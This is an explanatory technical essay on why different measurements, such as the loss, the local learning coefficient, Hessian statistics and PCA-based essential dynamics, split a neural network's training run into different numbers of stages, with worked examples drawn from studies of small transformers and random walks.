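# Why different signals divide neural network training into different numbers of stages

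## Training stages and the signals used to detect them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. At each training step, an algorithm runs the network on a batch of examples, scores the answers with a single number called the loss (lower is better), and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that should reduce the loss. A training run is the full sequence of steps, often tens of thousands and sometimes millions. The loss curve plots the loss against the step number. It usually drops steeply at first and flattens out later.

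Researchers often describe a training run as a series of stages, with the network mostly getting better at a different thing in each. They find these stages by looking for turning points in something they can measure. Different measurements of the same run can give different numbers of stages. For example, one can show a single long stage where another shows two.

Researchers track how a network changes during training by saving copies of its parameters, called checkpoints. At every checkpoint they compute some quantity, such as the loss or the accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems, and this quantity is a signal. Dividing a signal's curve into stages requires a rule, such as "put a boundary wherever the curve goes flat". A signal together with its rule is a detector. A boundary, sometimes called a "milestone", is the training step at which a detector ends one stage and begins the next.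 A stage is the period between two neighbouring boundaries, except that the first stage begins at the start of the run and the last stops at its end. A substage is a stage that lies inside a longer stage from another detector, or from another setting of the same detector.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) examines how a language model comes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Its checkpoints lie at irregular steps between 100 and 30,800, densely at first and sparsely later. The signal is the gap in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The rule for detecting stages is a changepoint algorithm, which searches a series for places where its statistical behaviour shifts. The study interprets a changepoint as the step at which the model's grammatical ability changed in kind, but the algorithm outputs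 only a step number, and a different algorithm run on the same gap could output a different one.

Some signals consist of many numbers at each checkpoint, such as the network's answers to thousands of test questions. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes them with a few numbers. It finds the direction along which the signal varies most across checkpoints, then the perpendicular direction along which the remaining variation is greatest, and so on. Plotting each checkpoint's position along the top two or three directions shows the run as a path, and a detector can place boundaries where the path bends. Essential dynamics (ED) does this with a network's outputs.

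### How two divisions of one run can disagree

Imagine a run of 100 steps and two detectors, A and B, that each produce a set of boundaries.

| Detector A | Detector B | Number of stages | Shared boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| {10, 50} | {10, 30, 50} | 3 and 4 | 10 and 50 |
| {10, 50} | {20, 70} | 3 and 3 | none |
| {10, 50} | {20, 35, 70} | 3 and 4 | none |

If detector A places stage boundaries at steps 10 and 50, and detector B places them at steps 10, 30 and 50, the disagreement is mild. B keeps both of A's boundaries and splits the middle stage at step 30, so B refines A and the two divisions are nested. They can both be right, just as a map of provinces and a map of districts can.

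The pair {10, 50} and {20, 70} arguably agree less well, even though both detectors find three stages, because they share no boundary. If the stages are numbered in order, the detectors assign different numbers to steps 10 to 20 and 50 to 70, which make up 30 of the 100 steps. If all four boundaries mark real changes, the run has five stages and each detector has missed half of the changes. Equal counts can also result from the settings, since most rules have a threshold or penalty that somebody can adjust until the rule gives three stages. A matching count is therefore weak evidence of agreement until someone has compared where the boundaries fall.

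Suppose detector A puts boundaries at {10, 50} and detector B puts them at {20, 35, 70}. They find three and four stages, as in the nested case, so a reader who knows only the counts cannot tell the two cases apart. Although 35 falls inside A's stage from 10 to 50, it is the additional boundary only if B's 20 and 70 mark the same changes as A's 10 and 50.

Detectors can only place boundaries at saved checkpoints, and noise in the signal shifts them, so boundaries from two detectors shouldn't be expected to coincide exactly. A comparison needs a stated distance within which two boundaries count as the same. At a distance of 5 steps, the last pair in the table has no boundaries in common. At 20 steps, the pair becomes nested, with 35 as the extra boundary, although A's 50 could equally be matched with B's 35. The chosen distance is therefore another setting, and it can determine which kind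 of disagreement a pair of detectors has.

### Where the idea of stages comes from

In developmental psychology, Jean Piaget used the word "stage" to describe children's thinking. Psychologists who built early neural networks wanted to know whether their networks developed in the same stepwise way. One test case was the balance-scale problem, in which the learner must say which side of a loaded beam will go down. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated earlier simulations of this problem by McClelland and by McClelland and Jenkins. They applied tests from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with sudden transitions, and found no evidence of stage transitions in the network's performance. Analogous tests on data from real cognitive development had found such evidence.

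Later work cites this paper to show that the idea is old, which is fair as long as readers remember that its result was negative. That result also applies to only one detector, which used the criteria of catastrophe theory to look for transitions in performance on balance-scale problems. Another signal might have shown a transition in the same networks.

Research on language models has shaped much of the modern discussion of training stages. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it, which make up its context. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network whose attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Prediction gets easier as the context gets longer because the network uses what it has just read, even though its parameters stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context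 learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured it as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context.

They traced much of the ability, at least in small models, to induction heads. Suppose token A is followed by token B in a text, and A later appears again. An attention head in one layer has already marked each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head, in a later layer, uses these marks to find the B that followed the earlier A, attends to it and raises the predicted probability of B. This works for any A and B, including sequences that were not in the training data. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, a model with induction heads gets much better at predicting the end of the name "Dursleys" once the name has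 appeared a few times. Because the mechanism needs two heads working in sequence, a standard transformer with one layer cannot form it.

What made this a story about stages was the timing. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a narrow window early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Four signals moved in that window:

- the gain from context rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss);
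- attention heads began to score as induction heads on a test with repeated random sequences;
- the loss curve showed a small bump, the only place in training where it was not convex;
- the path of the models' per-token losses, reduced to two dimensions by PCA, turned sharply.

Olsson and colleagues called the event a phase change. It is close to an ideal case because all the signals change together, but their agreement is a little less independent than it looks. The researchers chose the window from the slope of the in-context learning score and highlighted the same interval in the other plots. For the large models they had only 15 points in time, and they acknowledge that coincidence is less surprising with so few measurements. They also point out that the loss curve averages over many thousands of tokens, so a change has to be widespread to show up in it. Smaller changes may line up much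 less well across signals.

The step at which induction heads appear depends on the training set-up. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal in-context learning task in a modified transformer and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Comparing stage boundaries by step number therefore makes sense within a single run, but across runs with different set-ups one has to compare the changes themselves.

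### The two transformers of Hoogland and colleagues

Much of the evidence on conflicting stage counts comes from two small networks that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained for *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The paper first appeared in February 2024, and then in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

One network is a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and 3,355,016 parameters. It is "attention-only", meaning it lacks the feed-forward blocks that normally sit between attention layers. Hoogland and colleagues chose this design, the smallest standard one in which induction heads can form, to compare their results with the earlier work. The model has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and a context length of 1,024 tokens. Training ran for 50,000 steps with 100 texts per step, about 5 billion tokens in total, from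 a subset of the Pile, a large public text collection. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in the vocabulary would have a loss of log 5,000, or about 8.5.

The other network never sees language. It has 51,717 parameters, in two layers of four attention heads with feed-forward blocks, and its job is linear regression from examples in its input. For each sequence a random process draws a hidden task *t*, a list of four numbers. It then draws up to eight inputs *x*, also of four numbers each, and computes for each one an output

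*y = t · x + noise*,

where the noise has variance 0.125. The network reads the pairs in order and has to predict each *y* from its *x* and the earlier pairs. The loss is the mean squared error. Because every sequence has a new *t*, remembering old tasks is useless, and the network can only do well by working out *t* from the context. A network that ignores the context can do no better than answer zero every time, at an average squared error of 4.125. One that knew *t* exactly would get down to 0.125, the noise. In-context learning here is the drop in error from the early examples to the later ones: Hoogland and colleagues compare the fourth with the first, which shows how well the network locates the task, and the eighth with the fourth, which shows how well it then refines its estimate.

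This second run lasted 500,000 steps. The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, rose over the first half and fell over the second. A stage boundary near step 250,000 could therefore be an effect of this schedule, and would need checking before it was attributed to the network. The language model was trained without such a schedule.

The two runs also differ in how often checkpoints were saved. The language model has 5,000 checkpoints, one every 10 steps, although most of the analysis used only one every 100 steps. The regression network has 190, of which 100 are evenly spaced and 90 are logarithmically spaced, concentrated near the start. Late in that run, neighbouring checkpoints can be almost 5,000 steps apart, so a brief stage could begin and end between them undetected.

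Hoogland and colleagues used the local learning coefficient (LLC) to divide each of the two runs into five stages. The LLC is roughly a measure of how little the parameters can shift without raising the loss. In the February 2024 version of the work, they also applied essential dynamics to both runs, which gave each a second set of stages.

### What rests on the count

Researchers use stage boundaries to decide where to look, since nobody inspects 5,000 checkpoints by hand. They take the network at the start and end of a stage, compare its predictions token by token, and search its attention heads for whatever has changed. If a detector merges two changes, researchers may never inspect the checkpoint between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that most transitions are too small to show in the slope of the overall loss, so a smooth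 slope is not evidence that nothing happened. A boundary that doesn't correspond to a real change can also mislead researchers, who will look for a change to explain it and may well find one. Safety was part of the interest for Olsson and colleagues, because if abilities can form abruptly, so can unwanted behaviour, and it would help to know when in training to check for it.

*Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) relates the number of transitions in image classifiers to their eventual accuracy. It measures how well each layer separates the image classes, and counts an epoch as a transition if this measure has changed in any layer by more than 5% of its starting value since the previous epoch. A shift of 18% spread evenly over three epochs therefore counts as three transitions, while a shift of 40% spread evenly over ten epochs counts as none. The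 study used the 5% threshold throughout and did not run a full sweep of other values, so it is hard to tell how much of the count's predictive power comes from the networks and how much from the choice of threshold.

Papers also reuse stage counts from earlier papers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) bases its analysis on the language model's five stages, LM1 to LM5. It describes the first four, in which the model learns common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns, and then develops the two kinds of attention head that make up the induction mechanism. For LM5, the paper records only that Hoogland and colleagues identified it as distinct and that its main changes remain undetermined. Similarly, no significant changes were found in the regression network's fifth stage. In both runs, the last stage is counted because the LLC rule placed a boundary before it. A rule that missed this boundary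 would have produced four stages that still included every known change.

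## Counting stages from the loss and the local learning coefficient

The loss curve is the natural first place to look for stages because everyone who trains a network has one. People usually look for a flat stretch followed by a drop, or for a bump like the one Olsson and colleagues found where induction heads form. There is theory behind this for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. These networks learn an increasingly detailed approximation of their data, one component at a time. Training slows near a saddle point, where the loss surface is flat but not at a minimum, then escapes and drops towards the next one. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and in these networks a plateau in the loss separates two stages.

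The loss shows stages less clearly in transformers. In the regression run, Hoogland and colleagues could see only two of their four LLC boundaries in the loss, at steps 1,000 and 40,000. Someone using the loss alone might therefore count three stages, compared with five using the LLC. The language model's loss has no clear plateaus.

It is also hard to count stages from the loss. The loss falls almost throughout training, so its slope rarely changes sign, and a "flat" stretch is one where the loss falls slowly. Readers may disagree about how slow that has to be, and their judgment can depend on how the loss is plotted. Suppose the loss drops by 0.1 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and by another 0.1 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. The second stretch is ten times flatter than the first on a linear time axis, but equally steep on a logarithmic one.

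### The LLC as a rate of shrinking volume

The loss is the height of a landscape at the point where the network's parameters currently sit. The LLC describes the shape of the ground around that point. Take a local minimum *w\** and collect all the nearby parameter settings whose loss exceeds the loss at *w\** by at most a small amount *h*. Call the volume of this set *V(h)*. As *h* shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, and the LLC, written λ, is the exponent that governs how fast:

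*V(h) ≈ c · h^λ*

Here *c* is a constant, and the full formula has an additional logarithmic factor that matters little for what follows. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings near *w\** are almost as good as *w\** itself. The landscape is then called degenerate at *w\**.

It is easiest to see with one parameter at a time. If the loss rises as *w*², the settings with an excess loss below *h* lie between −√*h* and √*h*. Their range shrinks as *h*^(1/2), so this direction contributes 1/2 to the LLC. If the loss rises as *w*⁴, the range shrinks as *h*^(1/4) and the contribution is 1/4. If the parameter has no effect on the loss, the range doesn't shrink at all and the contribution is 0. Making *h* 10,000 times smaller narrows the quadratic direction by a factor of 100 and the quartic one by a factor of 10, and leaves the unused one as it was. In general, a direction in which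 the loss rises as *w*^(2*k*) contributes 1/(2*k*), the per-direction coefficient in *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026). When the loss is a sum of such terms, the contributions add up:

| Loss near the minimum | Contributions | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| *w₁*² + *w₂*² + *w₃*² | 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 | 3/2 |
| *w₁*² + *w₂*², with *w₃* unused | 1/2 + 1/2 + 0 | 1 |
| *w₁*² + *w₂*⁴ + *w₃*⁴ | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 | 1 |

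The last two landscapes have the same LLC, although one depends on only two of the parameters and the other depends on all three. A network could in principle move from one to the other without the LLC changing. Multiplying *w₁*² by 100 doesn't change the LLC either, because the factor only changes *c*. This is why Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing a low LLC as a broad, gently sloping basin.

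The LLC of a network with *d* parameters can be at most *d*/2, which is 25,858.5 for the regression network. It can also fall during training. Suppose one layer's output feeds a second layer that produces 64 numbers, and that output loses one of its dimensions. The 64 weights that multiply this dimension no longer affect anything, and if each had contributed 1/2 to the LLC, the LLC falls by 32. This argument applies only if the dimension vanishes completely, whereas in real networks such components only come close to zero. Hoogland and colleagues saw several such collapses in the regression network but did not establish that they caused its LLC to fall.

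### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can compute *V(h)* directly for a network with three million parameters. Lau, Furman and colleagues, in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), proposed an estimator instead, and Hoogland and colleagues applied it to one checkpoint after another:

*λ̂ = nβ [ E(ℓₙ(w)) − ℓₙ(w\*) ]*

In this formula *w\** stands for the checkpoint's parameters, and *ℓₙ* is the average loss over *n* examples. *E* is an average over parameter settings *w* drawn at random from the neighbourhood of *w\**, where the probability of drawing *w* is proportional to

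*exp( −nβ ℓₙ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w\*‖² ).*

This distribution is the localized posterior. Its first term favours settings with a low loss, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly. The second term favours settings close to *w\**, and the localization strength γ sets how close the samples stay. The estimator is the average increase in loss from *w\** to the sampled settings, multiplied by *nβ*.

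A short calculation that ignores γ shows why this gives λ. The volume with an excess loss of at most *h* grows as *h*^λ, so the density of volume at *h* is proportional to *h*^(λ−1). The posterior weights this density by *exp(−nβh)*. The average of *h* is then λ/(*nβ*), and multiplying by *nβ* gives λ. A quadratic direction raises the average loss by 1/(2*nβ*), and a quartic direction raises it by half as much.

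Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) supplies the random draws. It works much like training with added noise. A chain of samples starts at *w\** and repeats the move

*w ← w − (ε/2) [ nβ ∇ℓ(w) + γ (w − w\*) ] + noise,*

where *∇ℓ* is the gradient of the loss on a random batch, ε is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε. The gradient pulls the chain downhill, the γ term pulls it back towards *w\**, and the noise keeps it moving. The average loss along the chain then stands in for *E*.

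At each checkpoint of the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps. For the regression network, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each. Training the language model took about 6 GPU hours, and measuring it took about 200. They reused the same random noise and batches at every checkpoint, which smooths the curve without changing its overall shape.

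The estimates depend on these settings, and settings that suit one network may fail on another. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tuned the settings separately for its five experiments to keep the estimates numerically stable, with step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, settings carried over from another experiment gave an LLC of 157 ± 57 for a whole model, while a sampler restricted to one block of the same model gave 147 ± 2. The estimate for a single dead unit was negative, which is impossible for a true LLC.

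A negative estimate means that the chain found places with a lower loss than its starting point. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) explains that if *w\** has a fairly high loss and the step size is badly chosen, the chain can move to a different, better solution and sample there instead. Smaller steps help, but the chain then needs more of them. Chen and colleagues chose the step size by hand for each group of solutions with a similar loss. They treat the estimator as valid for ranking solutions by degeneracy but warn that the correct value is harder to get. A ranking is enough to determine whether the LLC rose or fell between two checkpoints, but not how steeply, which a rule for finding plateaus also needs.

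### From free energy to plateaus

The reason for treating a flat spot in the LLC curve as a boundary comes from Bayesian inference, and in particular from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate landscapes. Bayesian inference does not settle on one parameter setting. It gives every setting a probability and updates these probabilities, the posterior, as examples come in. To compare two regions of parameter space, one computes the free energy of each region *W*,

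*Fₙ(W) = −log ∫ exp(−nℓₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,*

where the integral runs over *W* and φ is the prior, the distribution before any data. The region with the lowest free energy gets most of the posterior. Watanabe's formula approximates it for large *n* as

*Fₙ(W) ≈ nL + λ log n,*

where *L* is the loss at the region's best point and λ is the LLC there. The first term penalizes a poor fit and the second penalizes complexity. The fit matters more and more as *n* grows, because *n* grows much faster than log *n*.

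Suppose one region has a loss of 0.52 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 30. After 1,000 examples their free energies are about 589 and 707, so nearly all the probability lies in the first region. After 100,000 examples they are about 52,115 and 50,345, and nearly all the probability lies in the second. The free energies are equal near *n* = 9,100, and around that point the first region's share of the posterior drops from 99% to 1% within roughly 500 examples. A plot of the dominant region's LLC against *n* would be flat at 10 while the posterior is settled in the first region, jump to 30 at the transition, and stay flat once the posterior has settled in the second.

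Hoogland and colleagues apply this picture to training. They place stage boundaries where the LLC curve briefly levels off, so each stage is a rise or fall between two boundaries. In a Type A stage, as in the example, the loss falls while the LLC rises, meaning the model becomes more complex. In a Type B stage, the LLC falls while the loss stays about the same. The language model has one Type B stage, LM3, and the regression network has two, LR3 and LR4. The other seven stages are Type A.

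Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that this is an analogy. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the family of algorithms people use to train networks in practice, moves a single point through parameter space and has no posterior. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls Bayesian learning the best understood learning method for singular models and lists SGD as a separate method. The most direct evidence for a connection comes from Chen and colleagues, who studied small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Both Bayesian inference and SGD went through rapid transitions between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at those transitions. It is unknown whether this connection holds in general.

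The theory also defines the LLC at a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training is normally not at one. In the February 2024 version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues call it surprising that the estimator works there at all, and they admit that the method goes beyond what the theory justifies. In practice, a large enough γ keeps the estimates stable by stopping the chains from moving to lower loss. But γ then has some influence on the curve whose plateaus are supposed to mark the stages.

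The LLC curves also differ in shape. The LLC is constant for most of the Bayesian example, with quick changes in between, whereas in the training runs it changes most of the time and pauses only briefly. For example, LM4 alone lasts 8,500 of the language model's 50,000 steps. Hoogland and colleagues plausibly expect changes to be more gradual in larger models than in small autoencoders, but the free-energy formula doesn't imply this.

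Type B stages fit the formula least well. If two regions have exactly the same loss, the one with the lower LLC has the lower free energy at every sample size above 1, so the two terms predict no sample size at which the posterior should switch between them. Any delay would have to come from the smaller terms that the approximation leaves out. Hoogland and colleagues regard a full theoretical account of these stages as an open problem.

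### The plateau rule and its settings

The rule that turns an LLC curve into stages has three steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process, a flexible smooth curve, to the LLC estimates, so that sampling noise does not create false turns.
2. Calculate the slope of the smooth curve with respect to the logarithm of the step number.
3. Find the local minima of the absolute slope and keep those that lie below a small tolerance. Each of them is a boundary.

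If the slopes at eight successive checkpoints are 20, 12, 3, 9, 15, 6, −4 and −10, the absolute slope has one local minimum at the 3 and another between the 6 and the −4, where the smooth curve must cross zero. With a tolerance of 5, both minima count as boundaries and there are three stages, while with a tolerance of 2, only the second counts and there are two. Requiring a local minimum keeps neighbouring checkpoints from all counting as boundaries. With a tolerance of 10, for example, the 3 and the 9 beside it are both small enough, but only the 3 is a local minimum.

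The boundary between 6 and −4 separates a Type A stage from a Type B stage. The slope changes sign there, so it reaches zero at some point and falls within any tolerance. Between two stages of the same type, the slope only dips towards zero and rises again, as it does around the 3, so the boundary is counted only if the chosen tolerance is large enough.

Four of the eight published boundaries are sign changes: the start and end of LM3, the start of LR3 and the end of LR4. The other four, which separate LM1 from LM2, LM4 from LM5, LR1 from LR2 and LR3 from LR4, belong to this second group and need the tolerance. At a tolerance of zero, each run would have three stages instead of five. The boundary between LR1 and LR2 is also visible in the loss, which doesn't depend on the LLC rule, so a boundary isn't an artefact just because it needs the tolerance.

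Hoogland and colleagues name four choices to which the rule is sensitive:

- **The interval between checkpoints.** As with any detector, a brief pause can fall between two of them.
- **The amount of smoothing.** Heavy smoothing can iron out a real dip in the slope, and light smoothing can leave a dip that is only noise.
- **Whether to differentiate with respect to *t* or log *t*.** The slope against log *t* is *t* times the slope against *t*. An LLC that rises by 0.001 per step has a logarithmic slope of 1 at step 1,000 and of 100 at step 100,000. Sign changes stay where they are, since zero times anything is zero, but a dip that passes on one scale may fail on the other. Hoogland and colleagues use log *t* because the LLC changes less as training goes on.
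- **The tolerance.** A looser value admits near-plateaus and so adds substages.

The SGLD settings arguably belong on the list too. If a different step size doubled every LLC estimate, the sign changes would occur at the same points, but every slope would double, so fewer of the dips between stages of the same type would fall within a fixed tolerance.

The 2025 version of the paper keeps the rule essentially as it was in February 2024. It describes the smoothing as light and the tolerance as small, but neither version's description of the rule gives a number for the tolerance, so a reader can't reproduce the count of five from the written description alone. Hoogland and colleagues point out that once someone has fixed the settings, the rule finds the stages without further human judgment. They did use some judgment in the 2024 version, which mentions that LM5 might split into further stages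 but draws no conclusion because the LLC estimates are so noisy late in training.

### What the Hessian measures

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is a more familiar way to describe the loss landscape around a checkpoint. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Researchers often track the largest eigenvalue, which is the greatest curvature in any direction, and the trace, which is the sum of these curvatures.

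The loss 100*w₁*² + *w₂*² + *w₃*⁴ has curvatures (Hessian eigenvalues) of 200, 2 and 0 at its minimum, so the trace is 202 and the largest eigenvalue is 200. The LLC is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4, or 5/4. Halving the coefficient 100 cuts the trace to 102 but doesn't change the LLC. Deleting *w₃*⁴, so that *w₃* has no effect, lowers the LLC to 1 without changing the trace or the number of nonzero eigenvalues, because a quartic direction and an unused one both have zero curvature at the minimum. Similarly, *w₁*⁴ + *w₂*⁴ and *w₁*²*w₂*⁴ both have an all-zero Hessian at the origin, although their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4.

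Hoogland and colleagues estimated the trace and the largest eigenvalues throughout the regression run, using batches of 1,024 examples. Early in LR2, the curvature and the LLC rose together. The curvature began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC kept rising until step 40,000. Both fell during the first part of LR3, until the curvature began to rise at about step 120,000 while the LLC kept falling. This second turn in the curvature is close to the LLC boundary at 126,000, but the turn at 20,000 is not close to any of the four LLC boundaries. The 2024 version still cites the earlier turn as support for a possible substage boundary inside LR2.

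According to the 2024 version, the Hessian statistics miss two of the four LLC boundaries; according to the 2025 version, they miss three. The LLC boundaries are at the same steps in both versions, so the difference must come from the Hessian side of the comparison. The versions may differ in how clear a turn in the Hessian statistics has to be, or how close to an LLC boundary, to count as a match.

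## Counting stages from the path of a network's outputs

The LLC and the Hessian both describe the loss landscape around a checkpoint's parameters. Essential dynamics (ED) uses only the network's outputs, and places stage boundaries where their path during training turns in a particular way.

The name comes from molecular dynamics, where researchers use the same method to find the main motions of a protein. In the February 2024 version of *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used the turns mainly to check the boundaries they had already found with the LLC. But the turns also give their own count of stages, since two turns divide a run into three.

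### From outputs to a curve

The method has five steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of inputs and record the network's outputs on them at each checkpoint. A language model with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens produces 5,000 numbers for each position in a text, so 1,000 positions give a column of five million numbers. Each column is a point in function space, which has one dimension per number.
2. Put the columns side by side, one per checkpoint, and apply PCA. Keep the top three components.
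3. Calculate each checkpoint's position along each component. This is its score, written γ₁(*t*), γ₂(*t*) or γ₃(*t*) for training step *t*.
4. Smooth each score over time by averaging neighbouring checkpoints with Gaussian weights. For the language model, the standard deviation of these weights grew from 50 at the start to 160 at step 30,000.
5. Plot the smooth curve in pairs of components (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3) and look for turns.

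In both runs, the three components together account for about 78% of the variance, so these plots leave out roughly a fifth of the movement.

### Osculating circles, vertices and cusps

At any point where a curve bends, the circle that fits it best is called the osculating circle. It touches the curve at that point, runs in the same direction there and bends equally sharply. The circle is smaller where the curve bends more sharply.

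Take the parabola (*t*, 1 − *t*²), an arch whose top is at *t* = 0. The osculating circle at the top has radius 1/2 and centre (0, 1/2). The squared distance from a point on the parabola to this centre is

*t*² + (1/2 − *t*²)² = 1/4 + *t*⁴.

The *t*² terms cancel and there is no *t*³ term, so the distance to the centre barely changes near the top. At *t* = 0.1 the curve has moved by about 0.1, but the squared distance has only gone from 0.25 to 0.2501. A point where the *t*² and *t*³ terms are both absent is called a vertex. At other points on the parabola, the distance to the circle's centre has a *t*³ term, and the curve leaves its circle sooner.

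The evolute is the path that the centre of the osculating circle follows as one moves along the curve. For the parabola it is (−4*t*³, 1/2 − 3*t*²). The centre stays within about 0.03 of (0, 1/2) between *t* = −0.1 and *t* = 0.1, but travels about 2.7 between *t* = 0.9 and *t* = 1.1. The evolute therefore has a sharp point at (0, 1/2), directly below the vertex. In practice, one can find vertices by drawing many osculating circles and looking for a bundle that nearly coincide, or by looking for sharp points in the evolute.

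Sometimes the curve has a sharp point, or cusp, which is the limiting case of a vertex where the circle has radius zero. The curve (*t*², *t*³), for example, reaches the origin, stops and turns back. Its squared distance from the origin is *t*⁴ + *t*⁶, which is as flat as the parabola's. Hoogland and colleagues define a cusp as a point where the first and second derivatives both vanish. This is stricter than necessary, since only the first derivative vanishes in the example. When they read the plots, they look for points where the direction changes abruptly.

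### Forms and their potentials

Smoothing could create a vertex in one plot, so Hoogland and colleagues ignore a turn that appears in only one pair of components. They look for a training step at which all three pairs have a vertex or a cusp. There must also be a single point *Q* = (*q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃) whose positions in the three plots are the three centres. This point is a form and lies in function space, so it assigns an output to every input just as a checkpoint does. The network may never compute it, because the path goes around the form rather than through it.

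The form potential is the squared distance from the network's outputs to the form. While the path circles the form, the potential should have a flat bottom like that of 1/4 + *t*⁴. The form's range of influence is the period over which the potential stays flat. The language model has two forms. The first has its vertex near step 7,000 and a range of influence from step 6,500 to 10,000. The second has its vertex near step 17,700 and a range of influence from step 17,500 to 25,000. The second range is lopsided, with the vertex 200 steps after its start and 7,300 steps before its end. A curve like *t*⁴ is symmetric, so a circular orbit only loosely describes the path around this form.

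A form assigns outputs to inputs, so one can interpret it by looking at which inputs get extreme values. The language model's earlier form tends to assign large positive values where the next token starts a new word with a space, and large negative values where it doesn't. Hoogland and colleagues read this as a heuristic to keep words short. However, the form's coordinates are (99, −5, 14), so it points almost exactly along component 1, which shows the same pattern. The pattern may therefore reflect the component more than the turn.

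The later form has coordinates (−21, 33, 30) and is harder to explain this way. Its large positive values often fall on repeated sequences, such as the last part of "Europa" in a text that has already named the moon. Induction heads help with this kind of prediction, and component 2 doesn't show this pattern. This is decent evidence that the later form has some content of its own, although Hoogland and colleagues looked for an interpretation after finding the form.

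### Why the loss can keep falling

The language model's loss keeps falling smoothly while its outputs circle a form. Hoogland and colleagues explain how this could happen with a toy model. Suppose a simple heuristic gives fairly good answers on some of the inputs, and the network can learn it quickly. Near this heuristic, training behaves approximately as if the loss had two parts:

- *E*, the squared distance between the network's outputs and the heuristic's on those inputs;
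- *S*, the squared error on all the other inputs.

Suppose *E* falls quickly to 1.0 and then stays there for 1,000 steps, while *S* falls steadily from 5.0 to 4.6 over those steps. The sum falls from 6.0 to 5.6 without a plateau, even though learning on some of the inputs has paused. Because *E* is the form potential, the form marks the pause. In a saddle-to-saddle run, the whole network slows down and the loss plateaus, whereas here learning slows on only one part of the task. Hoogland and colleagues' working hypothesis is that such partial slowdowns also happen at the stage boundaries in larger networks.

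The toy model shows that a form and a smooth loss are compatible, but not that training produces forms. It assumes that *E* has a bottom as flat as *t*⁴, which is the property that needs explaining. It also leaves out the pull from the heuristic towards the correct answers, on the assumption that it is small compared with the pull towards the heuristic. But the pull towards the heuristic falls to zero at the bottom of *E*, so the approximation is least reliable at the form. The toy model also uses squared error, which the regression network minimizes but the language model does not.

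### A random walk also has smooth turns

The main objection to ED is that PCA can produce such turns when there are no stages. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyzes the path of a point that takes an independent random step each time.

In a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the random steps are nearly at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two points on the walk is then proportional to the number of steps between them. PCA scores depend only on these distances, so all such walks look alike after PCA, whatever random steps they took. The direction of greatest variance separates early points from late ones. The next separates the middle of the walk from its two ends. After a fraction *s* of the walk, the score on component *k* is proportional to

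(1/*k*) · cos(π*ks*).

The variance along a component is proportional to the square of its amplitude, which is 1/*k*². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, component *k* has a share of

6/(π²*k*²)

of the variance. The first three shares are 61%, 15% and 7%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match with both formulas.

The scores have turning points at fixed places. The score on component 1 falls throughout the walk, the score on component 2 turns halfway, and the score on component 3 turns after one third and again after two thirds. Plotting one cosine against another gives a Lissajous curve. If *x* is the score on component 1, scaled to run from 1 to −1, then the score on component 2 is *x*² − 1/2, a parabola with its vertex halfway through the walk. Applying ED to a random walk of 50,000 steps would therefore show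 a vertex at step 25,000 in this plot, even though nothing happened at that step.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also applied PCA to the parameters of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, as they trained it for 150,000 steps. In the middle of training, the plots looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that component 1 held more of the variance. The network still reached a validation accuracy of 71%, so a path can look like a random walk under PCA even while the network is improving.

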